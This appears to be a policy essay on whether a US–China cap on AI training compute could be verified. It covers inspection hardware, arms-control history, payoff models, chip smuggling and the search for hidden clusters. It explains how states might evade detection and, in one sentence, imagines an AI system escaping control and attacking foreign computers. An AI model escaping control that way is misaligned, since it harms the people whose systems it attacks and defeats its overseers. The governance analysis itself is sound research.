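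The design in Cankaya's working paper avoids this problem by keeping the computers in the host's data centre. At least three small clusters would do the same calculation in isolation. The host would trust one, the inspectors another, and a third party the last. The results would leave the room only if all the clusters agreed, and both sides would see exactly what came out. An American company's secrets would therefore never have to leave the United States, even in encrypted form.

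All three clusters might fit into three racks. If each held 32 H100s, the chips would cost about $3 million. The working paper's target is for the complete verification system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For 100,000 H100s, that means less than $300 million, and ideally less than $30 million.

Such a room would have to be extremely secure, because a few leaked bits could matter when the computers handle a company's models and its customers' data. Neither version is ready. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that the firm is building a pilot system for recomputation with network taps. According to Lucid Computing, Amodo's own review of the field rates the security of recomputation servers as not on track, and nobody has started testing recomputation with experts who try to defeat it.

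### Joint experiments in arms control

Rival states have developed verification equipment together before. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which brought together seismologists from East, West and neutral countries. The group organised large trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995, in which dozens of countries exchanged earthquake data to test how well they could detect nuclear explosions. The sensor network of the 1996 test-ban treaty grew out of this work.

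The United States and the Soviet Union also tested equipment on each other's explosions. They had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, and the two sides disagreed about how to measure the size of a test. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, scientists from both countries measured an American explosion in Nevada in August and a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September. The Americans lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb and worked out the explosion's power from how quickly the shock wave crushed and shortened the cable. The two governments agreed on detailed verification rules in 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December.

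Equipment for measuring warheads has not had the same success. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on the Trilateral Initiative, a plan to let the IAEA check plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning the weapons' designs. A detector would measure the material, and a computer behind an "information barrier" would show only a green or red light. The partners developed prototypes and a model agreement but never put the plan into practice.

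The United Kingdom and Norway began a similar project in 2007. They built an information barrier and tried it in 2009 during a practice dismantlement that used radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. No arms-control treaty has adopted the barrier.

These cases suggest that states can agree on equipment more easily when it doesn't process their secrets. Each side could examine a seismometer or a crushed cable and compare the results with its own measurements. With the warhead equipment, the inspectors had to trust a light controlled by a computer, and the host had to trust that the computer revealed nothing else. Politics also played a part, since relations between Washington and Moscow changed greatly over these years. But Cankaya's working paper concludes that after three decades, researchers have not produced electronics that both sides trust, except for extremely simple chips.

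Equipment that checks AI training has to process secrets, so it resembles the warhead equipment more than the seismometers. The three-cluster design is a sensible response, because each government only has to trust its own computers. We don't know whether governments would accept it, and a joint trial like the one in 1988 would be a good way to find out.

### The cost of waiting

The Oxford Martin School estimates that governments would need about five years of serious effort before they could verify rules on computation in data centres. It thinks engineers could design, build and install devices outside the chips much sooner, in as little as several months. Both timelines depend on political will. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but expect that states could get around the equipment until researchers make substantial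 progress.

A five-year effort to build the equipment would end in late 2031 if it began now, and five years is a long time for a compute cap. If algorithms kept improving by a factor of three each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, members would have to lower a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP by a factor of 243 over that time to prevent the same abilities. The new cap would be about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which 16 H100s at 50% utilisation could reach in six days. Even if the equipment worked perfectly at declared sites, a small undeclared cluster would by then be enough to break the cap.

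The rate may well slow, and some of the equipment could be ready early, but these numbers are still a strong argument against delaying a treaty until the whole system is ready.

Signing a treaty before the equipment is ready can also narrow what the treaty covers, as the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963 showed. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the negotiators argued about inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington asked for seven, according to War on the Rocks. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Better seismometers might have helped, but War on the Rocks stresses that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Negotiators of a compute cap could make a similar compromise by leaving out military data centres, which would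 greatly weaken the treaty.

Members could avoid some of the delay by installing the equipment in stages. Human inspectors could start work while engineers built the gateways, and the gateways could start recording before the secure clusters were ready. Because the host would have to keep the data, inspectors could check the first year's work in the fourth year, with better software than anyone has today. A government planning an illegal run would have to worry about methods that did not exist yet. But if inspectors found the run three years later, the government would have had the forbidden model all that time.

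## The case against a verified cap

Better inspectors and equipment would not win over every opponent of a cap. Some think that verification cannot work at all. Others could object even if it worked perfectly, because they believe that restraint would give up a valuable lead, that total computation is a poor measure of danger, or that no government would act on a violation.

### Whether cheating could be detected

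In September 2026, just after American AI executives called for slower development, President Trump's technology adviser David Sacks told Fox News that, unlike in the Cold War, it would be impossible to verify whether the other side kept its promises. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said of China, as quoted in the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

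The technical argument for this view begins with the difference between missiles and chips. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses a comparison by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and looks like nothing else. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so a ban on biological weapons is much harder to check than a limit on missiles. AI data centres fall in between, because satellites can see them but the same chips have many lawful uses.

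Distributed training could also make illegal runs harder to see. Copies of a model train at several sites and exchange their adjustments only occasionally, so the links between sites can be much slower than those an ordinary cluster needs. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run on 100,000 H100s spread over 20 data centres. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that many small sites, each too small to require declaration under the drafts, could together exceed the drafted caps. This weakens the reasoning behind the MIRI agreement's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, because that reasoning assumes that chips outside declared sites would need years to reach an illegal total.

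Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish this from decentralised training, in which a community of contributors supplies the computing power. Inspectors would then have to deal with many owners, perhaps in several countries, and might find it hard to shut down the training run.

Rahman, who works at MIRI, bases the finding on a simulation. The largest published run of this kind used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly half the MIRI cap, so nobody has shown how well the method works at the largest scales. Rahman thinks governments can still detect such projects by combining chip registers with whistleblowers, challenge inspections and ordinary intelligence. Splitting a run wastes computing power, so a cheater needs more chips in total, and a register that covers most of the world's chips makes it harder to obtain them unnoticed.

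The researcher Mueller doubts that any such system could work. He argues that AI computation is "just distributed computing", and that governing it would require total control over the world's networked computers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this the strongest sceptical position and warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. For now, Mueller's conclusion goes too far, because large runs still depend on expensive chips from a few manufacturers. It would be much more convincing if ordinary computers could do the same work.

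AI Frontiers proposes placing inspectors inside AI companies. They could make unapproved runs there hard to hide, but they would not see a secret project elsewhere, and no treaty can guarantee that someone would find one.

Opponents of a nuclear test ban argued effectively that detection was not certain. A bomb exploded in a large underground cavity shakes the ground less, and Daley recounts how opponents assumed the conditions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining risk as disqualifying. Supporters answered that the trick was difficult and that getting caught would have serious consequences. Opponents of a compute cap could make the same argument about distributed training. A fairer test is whether the chance of detection is high enough to make cheating not worth the risk, which depends on how much a cheat could gain.

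### What a lead is worth

Sacks thinks the United States has a great deal to lose. In June he put its lead over China at six to nine months and said that "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. He said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that if America pauses, China "will race ahead".

That warning concerns a pause by one country, whereas a cap would bind both. But Scher and colleagues concede that even their agreement would give up the American technological lead. Whether that is a good trade depends on how each government values the possible outcomes. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the value to the United States and the second is the value to China. The numbers are invented to show how the argument works.

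| | China keeps the cap | China cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **United States keeps the cap** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **United States cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without verification, each government does better by cheating whatever the other does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both therefore cheat and get 1, although both would prefer 3. Now suppose that inspectors may detect cheating early enough for the other government to resume its own training, which leaves the cheat with 1 instead of 5. If the chance of this is p, the average value of cheating is:

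5 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 5 − 4p

This is less than 3 whenever p is above one half. Inspectors who caught more than half of all violations in time would therefore make restraint stable, even if they missed many others.

If the first country to build a far more capable system gains lasting dominance, successful cheating might be worth 100 instead of 5. With the other numbers unchanged, inspectors would have to catch 98% of violations, and there is no evidence from past inspections that they could.

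The leader may also refuse to sign if winning the race would bring a decisive advantage. Lawfare describes the possible stakes of such a race as unassailable military dominance for the winner and annihilation for the loser. If winning is worth 100 and losing −100, an open race at even odds is worth 0 on average, so both countries would prefer a cap worth 3 to each. But a country with a 60% chance of winning would expect 20 from the race and refuse even a perfectly verified cap. Its rival would expect −20 and be eager to sign. Daley likewise concludes that a country that is behind may welcome monitoring, but the leader has no incentive to take part.

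Supporters of a cap answer that the race could kill the winner too. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. If extinction counts as −200, the leader's average payoff falls from 20 to −2, so it should prefer the cap. Sacks told CBS News that "these risks can be managed", so he would presumably use a much smaller probability. He and MIRI could therefore disagree about whether to sign even if they agreed about everything inspectors can do.

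Believing in the danger does much less to prevent cheating. With the same 10% risk of extinction, a secret run that escaped detection would still be worth 70 on average, and the share of violations that inspectors must catch to deter cheating would fall only from 98% to 97%. A government that signed the treaty because it feared a race might still cheat if it thought it could win in secret.

It is very uncertain whether a lead in AI would be decisive. Sacks estimates the lead at six to nine months, which suggests that the United States could not be confident of winning. That is a reason to accept a cap, but he concludes instead that America must not lose any time. Each government has to act on its own guess about how long a lead would last, which inspectors cannot determine.

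### Computation as a measure of danger

A cap on computation limits AI's abilities only as long as the same amount of computation produces roughly the same abilities. The threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. Rahman relies on the same study, so the two papers don't independently confirm the figure. For a treaty like MIRI's draft, which also restricts research, Rahman assumes a factor of 1.5 after corresponding with the drafters.

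The difference between these rates compounds quickly. The table shows how much computation it would take today to match what a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could do in three and five years. It also shows how far members would have to lower the cap and the 16-chip limit to hold abilities steady.

| Yearly gain | Years | What 10²⁴ FLOP could match | Cap needed (FLOP) | H100s allowed outside declared sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
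| 1.5 times | 3 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²³ | about 5 |
| 1.5 times | 5 | 7.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²³ | about 2 |
| 3 times | 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | about half of one |
| 3 times | 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²¹ | less than a tenth of one |

After three years at the faster rate, a legal run could achieve what once took 27 times the cap. Members can lower the cap in response, but they would then have to inspect more sites, including smaller ones. The owner of a standard server, which holds eight H100s, would have to declare it after one year at the faster rate and after two at the slower rate. Many universities and small companies would come under inspection, and inspectors would have to search for hidden clusters the size of a single machine. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor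 those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

The table also shows that if the MIRI agreement's ban on efficiency research slowed the yearly gain from 3 times to 1.5 times, the five-year gain would fall from 243 times to about 8. But such a ban is hard to enforce on small groups, so members could not be sure they had reached the slower rate.

Lowering the cap is also politically difficult. Under the MIRI agreement, permanent changes need the consent of both the United States and China, so either could block a lower cap while algorithms improved. A treaty could avoid annual negotiations by setting a fixed schedule, such as cutting the cap by one-third each year unless both governments agree to stop. That would offset a 1.5-fold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency.

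However, no schedule can account for a sudden advance. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Another invention of that size would undo about five years of scheduled cuts to the cap. Scher and colleagues also worry that their agreement would offer little protection against completely different methods that need far less computation.

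Developers can also improve a model's answers by having it do more computation when people use it. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. A model with 40 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, so 100,000 tokens of reasoning take 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, a hundred times as much as a 1,000-token answer. This computation does not count towards the cap because it does not change the model's parameters. Rahman notes that developers can use more of it to make up for less training.

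Members could limit such use too, but Scher and colleagues say this would require more intrusive controls. That is partly why they want a cap soon, since stopping further training is no longer enough once a model can cause a catastrophe or automate AI research.

Opponents are right that computation will not remain a good measure indefinitely, but the alternatives also have problems. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) ask whether a slowdown should limit models' capabilities, the allocation of computing power, or the resources that companies devote to new systems, and find that the industry has not agreed on a standard. A limit on capabilities would address the danger most directly, but developers can test capabilities only after at least part of the training is done. Daley defends computation as a measure for the near term because a large training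 run needs visible quantities of chips and power, and can leave evidence before the model is finished.

### What happens after detection

If inspectors find an illegal run, governments still have to act. The American strategist Fred Iklé studied this problem for the RAND Corporation during the first negotiations over a nuclear test ban. His study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), argues that the risk of detection will deter a government only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains.

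Iklé posed this question in a 1961 article titled "After Detection—What?". Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* that Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly, and thought sanctions would work better on cautious governments than on reckless ones. Iklé also distinguished between restoring the military balance and punishing the violator. If the injured country only restores the balance, the cheat may end up no worse off than without a treaty, a stance Iklé summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even".

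Punishment therefore reduces the share of violations that inspectors must catch. In the example above, a cheat who is caught still gets 1, the value of an open race. If punishment lowered this to −5, inspectors would need to catch only 20% of violations instead of 50%. But if secret success were worth 100, the same punishment would lower the requirement only from 98% to 92%.

The MIRI agreement provides for diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans, and lets members escalate to disrupting forbidden AI development by other means. It presumes that anyone who breaks its training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so accusers do not have to prove intent. It also includes a dispute process meant to prevent unnecessary "Protective Actions". Daley suggests starting with milder steps, such as extra inspections or the loss of market access, and wants the parties to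 agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach.

These measures could work against a small country that depends on imported chips, but they seem less likely to work against the United States or China. Sanctions on either would also hurt the countries that imposed them, and an attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed state could start a war. The most credible response may be for the other great power to resume training, a form of restoration that Iklé considered a weak deterrent.

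A response can also come too late. If inspectors discover a run after the operator has trained and copied the model, Daley writes, they have "information, not a warning". The low cap helps because Scher and colleagues set it below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would exceed the cap within hours, but it would need 19 days to reach the estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Rahman cites for GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, and more than six months to reach ten times that amount. Continuous monitoring could therefore give governments weeks or months to react to a very large run, though better algorithms would shorten that time.

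Critics of arms control doubt that governments would act on evidence of a violation. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026) argues that Washington is usually reluctant to do so because it wants to protect the arms-control process. Its study *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* looks for lessons in how states responded to violations of the Treaty of Versailles, a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, and the weapons programmes of Iraq and North Korea.

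Roberts is less pessimistic. By 2001 the United States had joined more than 30 arms-control measures, many with their own bodies for handling violations. An American negotiator credited sanctions with helping to win concessions from North Korea in the 1990s, though North Korea later acquired nuclear weapons. Roberts observes that states rarely join in punishing a violation that does not threaten them, and that Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's programme. If MIRI is right about the danger, an illegal training run threatens everyone, and a broad coalition should form against it, but a government that shares Sacks's view of the risk would have much less reason to join.

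### Agreements that ask for less

Some experts would start with agreements that do not limit computing power. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) favours confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and understand each other's conduct. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and Washington used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1972 the two countries agreed on measures to reduce the risk of crises at sea. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to create another such measure, a channel for AI incidents.

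Such measures can work without verification when the recipient doesn't have to trust the sender. If China warned that an AI system had escaped control and was attacking computers abroad, American companies could check their own networks. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that the two countries share methods for testing AI and making it safer. A laboratory that receives a new test can try it on its own models to see whether it works.

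A promise to announce large training runs offers less, because when a government announces nothing, its rival cannot tell whether there was no run or a secret one. The promise still has some value, since an intelligence service that discovers an unannounced run learns something about the other government's intentions. War on the Rocks similarly argues that departures from agreed behaviour can give early warning. But a government can abandon a voluntary measure at any time, as Russia did when it stopped sharing military data under the Vienna Document.

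Daley considers a stronger form of notification, in which governments declare large runs in advance and let the other side monitor them. A country in the lead would give up less than under a cap because development could continue. Notification would avoid the argument over limits, but nearly all the difficulties of inspection would remain, because the parties would still need chip inventories, reliable records and a way to search for undeclared runs.

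Sacks would leave a slowdown to the companies. According to Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate*, he told OpenAI and Anthropic to "go ahead" and slow down if they thought their models were too dangerous, and called China "very unlikely" to join a global agreement. A voluntary slowdown needs no foreign inspectors, but it would not restrain a competitor who disagreed, and either company could reverse its decision. Leicht and Singer think China's opposition to a slowdown may change if its own developers see signs of catastrophic risk in their models.

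Scher and colleagues see confidence-building as the first stage of a path to their full agreement. Governments could exchange information and practise transparency while they built support for limits. War on the Rocks warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself. Two governments could hold regular talks on AI risk for years while their companies trained ever larger models.

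## Whether a hidden cluster could be found

Treaty members can monitor declared chips through mutual inspection, an agency or measuring equipment, but none of these restrains a state that keeps a large cluster off the register. The value of a compute cap therefore depends heavily on whether other members could find such a cluster.

*How to Catch a GPU*, which two researchers at the Existential Risk Observatory published in July 2026, sorts the measures in eight proposals for AI agreements into three tasks: preventing forbidden use of monitored chips, keeping track of new chips, and finding existing undeclared chips. For each task, it examines how small a cluster can get before the measures fail. The measures for the first two tasks work fairly well, because inspectors know which chips they are watching and only a few factories make new ones. In the worst case, members can cut the power to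 a monitored site or halt production. They have no such fallback for hidden chips, which get harder to find as clusters shrink. The study covers only technical feasibility, not legal or commercial obstacles.

### Searching for buildings

The study rates three ways of finding a data centre from outside. These ratings assume that the state is not trying to hide it:

| Method | What it requires | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
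|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Nothing from the host | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Images from aircraft | Access to the host's airspace | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails |
| Electricity records | Help from power companies | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails |

The satellite ratings depend mainly on cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and turns nearly all of it into heat, so it normally needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery. It could fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have such equipment. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled machines as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 needs only the kind of air-conditioning units found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

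The only test behind the 10,000-chip limit used an image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer. The classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Four sites are very few, and *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that one study cannot establish the smallest detectable size. Intelligence agencies may do better with unpublished methods.

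Electricity records have a similar limit. A power company would notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use power around the clock. The study cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, roughly the load of 100 H100s.

A state that tries to hide a site can weaken all of these signals. The study therefore does not rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although it suggests the larger one would be difficult to conceal. It describes this part of the analysis as very uncertain. Scher and colleagues were more confident that inspectors could find clusters of both sizes.

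The size of cluster that a search must be able to find depends on the cap. At 40% utilisation, about 80 H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, and the number of chips needed rises in proportion to the cap. A search that found every cluster above 10,000 chips could therefore support a cap of about 10²⁶ FLOP, but not the MIRI agreement's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

Four of the eight proposals specify a cap, and two of those set it at 10²⁷ FLOP. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need eight years to reach that total. But training GPT-5 took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the cap would allow training runs 15 times as large. It would be easy to enforce from space but would do little to restrain the models its supporters fear.

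### Counting chips

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. Distributed training lets many small sites work as one, so finding the large buildings may not be enough, whereas all advanced chips come from a few suppliers. Inspectors would count the chips once and then keep them under watch. The basic sum is simple:

undeclared chips = chips produced − chips declared − chips certified as destroyed

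Public data already allow a rough search for hidden chips. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. The study calls these "chips", but the figures are in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI calculates from a chip's top speed with 8-bit numbers. One newer chip can count as two or more H100-equivalents, so a million missing H100-equivalents might be only half a million chips.

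Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese companies that are not named individually in the data. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. The study estimates that investigators could trace much of this too, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. That figure is a judgement, and elsewhere the study gives a range from hundreds of thousands to millions.

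The ownership figures are also less reliable than a count, because Epoch AI infers them from companies' statements, analysts' estimates and capital spending. In April 2026, it corrected an error that had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, which is as much as the entire quantity that might be missing.

Knowing the owner does not reveal the location, either. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers 15% of the 20.2 million, although the project looked only for the biggest sites. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Inspectors could account for most of the total by auditing those five, but they would probably spend more time on the thousands of smaller owners.

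A treaty would give inspectors the manufacturers' sales records and serial numbers, which should be much more accurate than public estimates. Even so, a 1% error would leave about 200,000 H100-equivalents unaccounted for. To be sure that no more than 1,000 were missing, inspectors would need an error below 0.005%. Chip accounting could therefore reveal a large diversion but could not rule out a small hidden cluster.

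### Trade records, payments and insiders

Customs records can show that more chips have entered a country than its declared sites could use. Inspectors can also compare two countries' records of the same trade. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The difference would buy roughly 100,000 H100s at MIRI's price of about $31,000 each. This gap is a reason to investigate, but it can't be used to count smuggled chips, because many of the servers may contain no AI chips and countries often record trade differently.

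Governments can also require banks to report unusual purchases of AI hardware. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* gives the example of an American bank whose report uncovered an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of over $100 million. But a government that funds a secret project may be able to stop its banks from reporting the purchases.

Whistleblowers can report activity that outsiders cannot see. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties, and three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money received $83 million in total. A treaty could offer similar rewards along with asylum. If each insider had a 1% chance of reporting a secret cluster, a project with 100 insiders would have a 63% chance of exposure, while one with 20 would have an 18% chance. Baker and colleagues caution that the effectiveness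 of whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices, and a government would choose loyal ones.

### Combining the evidence

Suppose a hidden cluster has a 50% chance of showing up in sales records, 60% in satellite images, 40% in electricity records and 30% through an insider. If the methods are independent, the chance that all four miss it is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 8%. Members would therefore have about a 92% chance of finding it, compared with 60% using satellite images alone.

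But real methods often fail together, because the government that plans the site may also control the company records, the power supply and the choice of staff. Suppose half of all secret projects are careless and half are careful:

| Method | Average | Careless project | Careful project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Satellite images | 60% | 90% | 30% |
| Electricity records | 40% | 70% | 10% |
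| Insiders | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| At least one method | 77% | 99.7% | 55% |

Each method is as good on average as before, but the overall chance of detection falls from 92% to 77%. Members would find nearly all of the careless projects but only about half of the careful ones, and a great power that decided to break the treaty would probably be careful.

False leads are also harder to eliminate when detection methods tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a country has 10,000 buildings that might each hold 1,000 chips, and satellite analysis wrongly flags 5% of them, or 500. If an independent check of electricity use also wrongly flags 5% of those, 25 remain, slightly more than the 20 challenge inspections a year that a member must accept under the MIRI agreement. But hospitals and cold stores have both large cooling machines and a steady demand for power, so both checks may wrongly flag them.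 If the second check flagged 40% of the 500, inspectors would have 200 buildings to visit, which would take ten years at 20 a year.

The longer a secret project has to run, the more time searchers have to find it. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on verification, points out that a state cheating in secret is caught if it fails to stay hidden even once. A run the size of GPT-5's would take about six months on 10,000 H100s and more than five years on 1,000. Suppose both clusters take four months to build, and other members have a 5% chance each month of discovering the larger one and a 1% chance of discovering the smaller. The chance of discovery before the run ends would then be 40% for the larger cluster and 49% for the smaller. For a run of only 10²⁴ FLOP, the smaller cluster would need one month after construction, and the chance of finding it in time would be about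 5%.

### Evidence from chip smuggling

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. At 40% utilisation, that many H100s would together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about an hour.

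Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways. It adjusted the total in public allegations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, for false claims and undetected cases, which gave 530,000. It also multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the amount each might sell, which gave 700,000. The final figure comes from a weighted combination of the two distributions.

The first method depends on the share of smuggling that is detected, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI assumes a middle value of 25%, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a range of 10 to 80%, although an endnote gives the upper end as 60%. Because the detection rate is assumed, treaty negotiators cannot use the estimate to judge how good detection is.

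Other estimates provide less confirmation than they seem to because they are not fully independent. CNAS (2025), a study by the think tank Center for a New American Security, found 132 offers of restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considered these data patchy and probably unreliable. CNAS estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk used that figure to project a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and Epoch AI's market estimate uses much of the CNAS method. If CNAS misjudged the number of sellers, the other two estimates would share part of the error.

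Chip smuggling has come to light in several ways. Reporters contacted sellers, who could advertise openly because selling the chips is legal inside China. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes messages that exposed shipments to China and Russia. The research organisation C4ADS (2026) combined Chinese government records with trade and company data to identify universities that had probably bought restricted chips directly.

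The two largest cases make up almost 90% of the computing power in the allegations. In one, reporters compared Megaspeed's imports of at least 136,000 Nvidia chips with the equivalent of about 86,000 that Nvidia had catalogued at the Singaporean company's sites. Treaty inspectors doing chip accounting would look for the same kind of gap. The allegation remains unproven, and a gap in the records does not show that the chips reached China.

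In the other case, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. They alleged in the indictment that $510 million worth reached China, though they appear to believe that at least half of the total did. Officials had stopped shipments to the buyer long before they made the allegations public. Investigators who catch a repeat smuggler can often reconstruct earlier deliveries, which helps punish the smuggler but comes too late to stop a training run that takes days or weeks.

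Inspectors under a treaty would have advantages over today's investigators. They could track each chip by serial number from the factory and check it again months later. A single check is not always enough. Nvidia staff inspected one $120 million order because of its size, but Epoch AI still lists its 2,400 chips among those smuggled. The importing government would also have a duty to help, whereas China has no obligation to enforce American export controls.

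But a secret government project would not advertise for customers, so much of the evidence behind the smuggling estimates would not exist. Those estimates also cover only how many chips entered China, not where they are now. The record so far suggests that members would eventually notice if tens of thousands of chips went missing from a commercial supply chain. It gives much less reason to expect that they would find a few thousand chips in government hands before the chips had been used.

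### The states that make the chips

Tracking new chips depends on access to a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the high-bandwidth memory these processors need. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that production is concentrated enough for every new chip to be tracked, and that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today.

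Inspectors could compare the records of different suppliers. If each processor of a given model needs eight memory stacks and the memory makers deliver 8 million, the packaging plants should finish about a million processors, minus defective ones. If the plants report only 900,000, they have to explain the missing 800,000 stacks. A cheat would need help from companies in at least two countries if South Korea and Taiwan both take part. Taiwan would need a special arrangement, since China claims it and would probably object to its signing as a state.

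Inspectors would need access to China's own factories from the start. Epoch AI reports that Huawei has, on paper, overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China. It expects Huawei's total output to be less than 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, mainly because memory is scarce, and says the figure could stay around 1% through 2028 if Huawei had only Chinese memory. But for every 10 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia makes, 1% is 100,000, enough for a cluster that could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours. The need for access would grow as China's memory makers expanded.

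A compute treaty would also need Singapore and other trading centres that chips pass through to help monitor shipments, even if they had few data centres of their own. Fortune (2025) reported that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and that Malaysia was planning tighter rules.

### Chips made before the treaty

If members track all new chips, they only have to search for those made before tracking began. These are the hardest to account for because inspectors did not see them leave the factory. Companies have resold some of them, and the sales records are spread over many firms. Some owners also have a reason not to declare their chips, since they would be admitting to having smuggled goods. A treaty could offer these owners an amnesty during the declaration period, although the United States might resent rewarding people who broke its export controls.

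Waiting for the old chips to wear out would not help much. If 5% failed each year, 77% would still work after five years, and better algorithms would let developers do more with them.

The number of untracked chips is also growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at the same rate and 5% of it remained untracked, 1 million untracked H100-equivalents would become 2.5 million after one year and more than 6 million after two. Governments could slow this growth without a treaty by requiring chip makers to record each chip's serial number and buyer, and buyers to report any resale.

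## Whether inspections would give away secrets

A government might refuse to admit inspectors even if they could reliably catch cheating, because they would also see things they had not come to check. Political scientists who study older arms-control treaties call this the transparency-security trade-off. *How to Catch a GPU* does not examine how the United States and China would verify each other's enforcement, but it warns that concerns about sovereignty may block an agreement before technical limits do.

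### How much transparency an agreement needs

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rival states don't open their territory to inspectors to make arms control possible. An arms race is expensive, and two rivals could save the money by agreeing in advance on the outcome it would produce. They rarely do, and the usual explanation is fear of cheating, which inspections could remove.

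Their model has two states. State B may secretly try to build a weapon, and state A watches for signs of it. Each attempt costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. If an attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ. If it succeeds, A learns of it anyway, because B wants to use the weapon as leverage. The chance that A finds out is therefore λ + τ(1 − λ), and B then loses its reward for complying. That reward can be at most S, the total that the two states save by avoiding a race. If G is what B gains from a successful attempt, and we ignore the discount on future payoffs, B will comply when:

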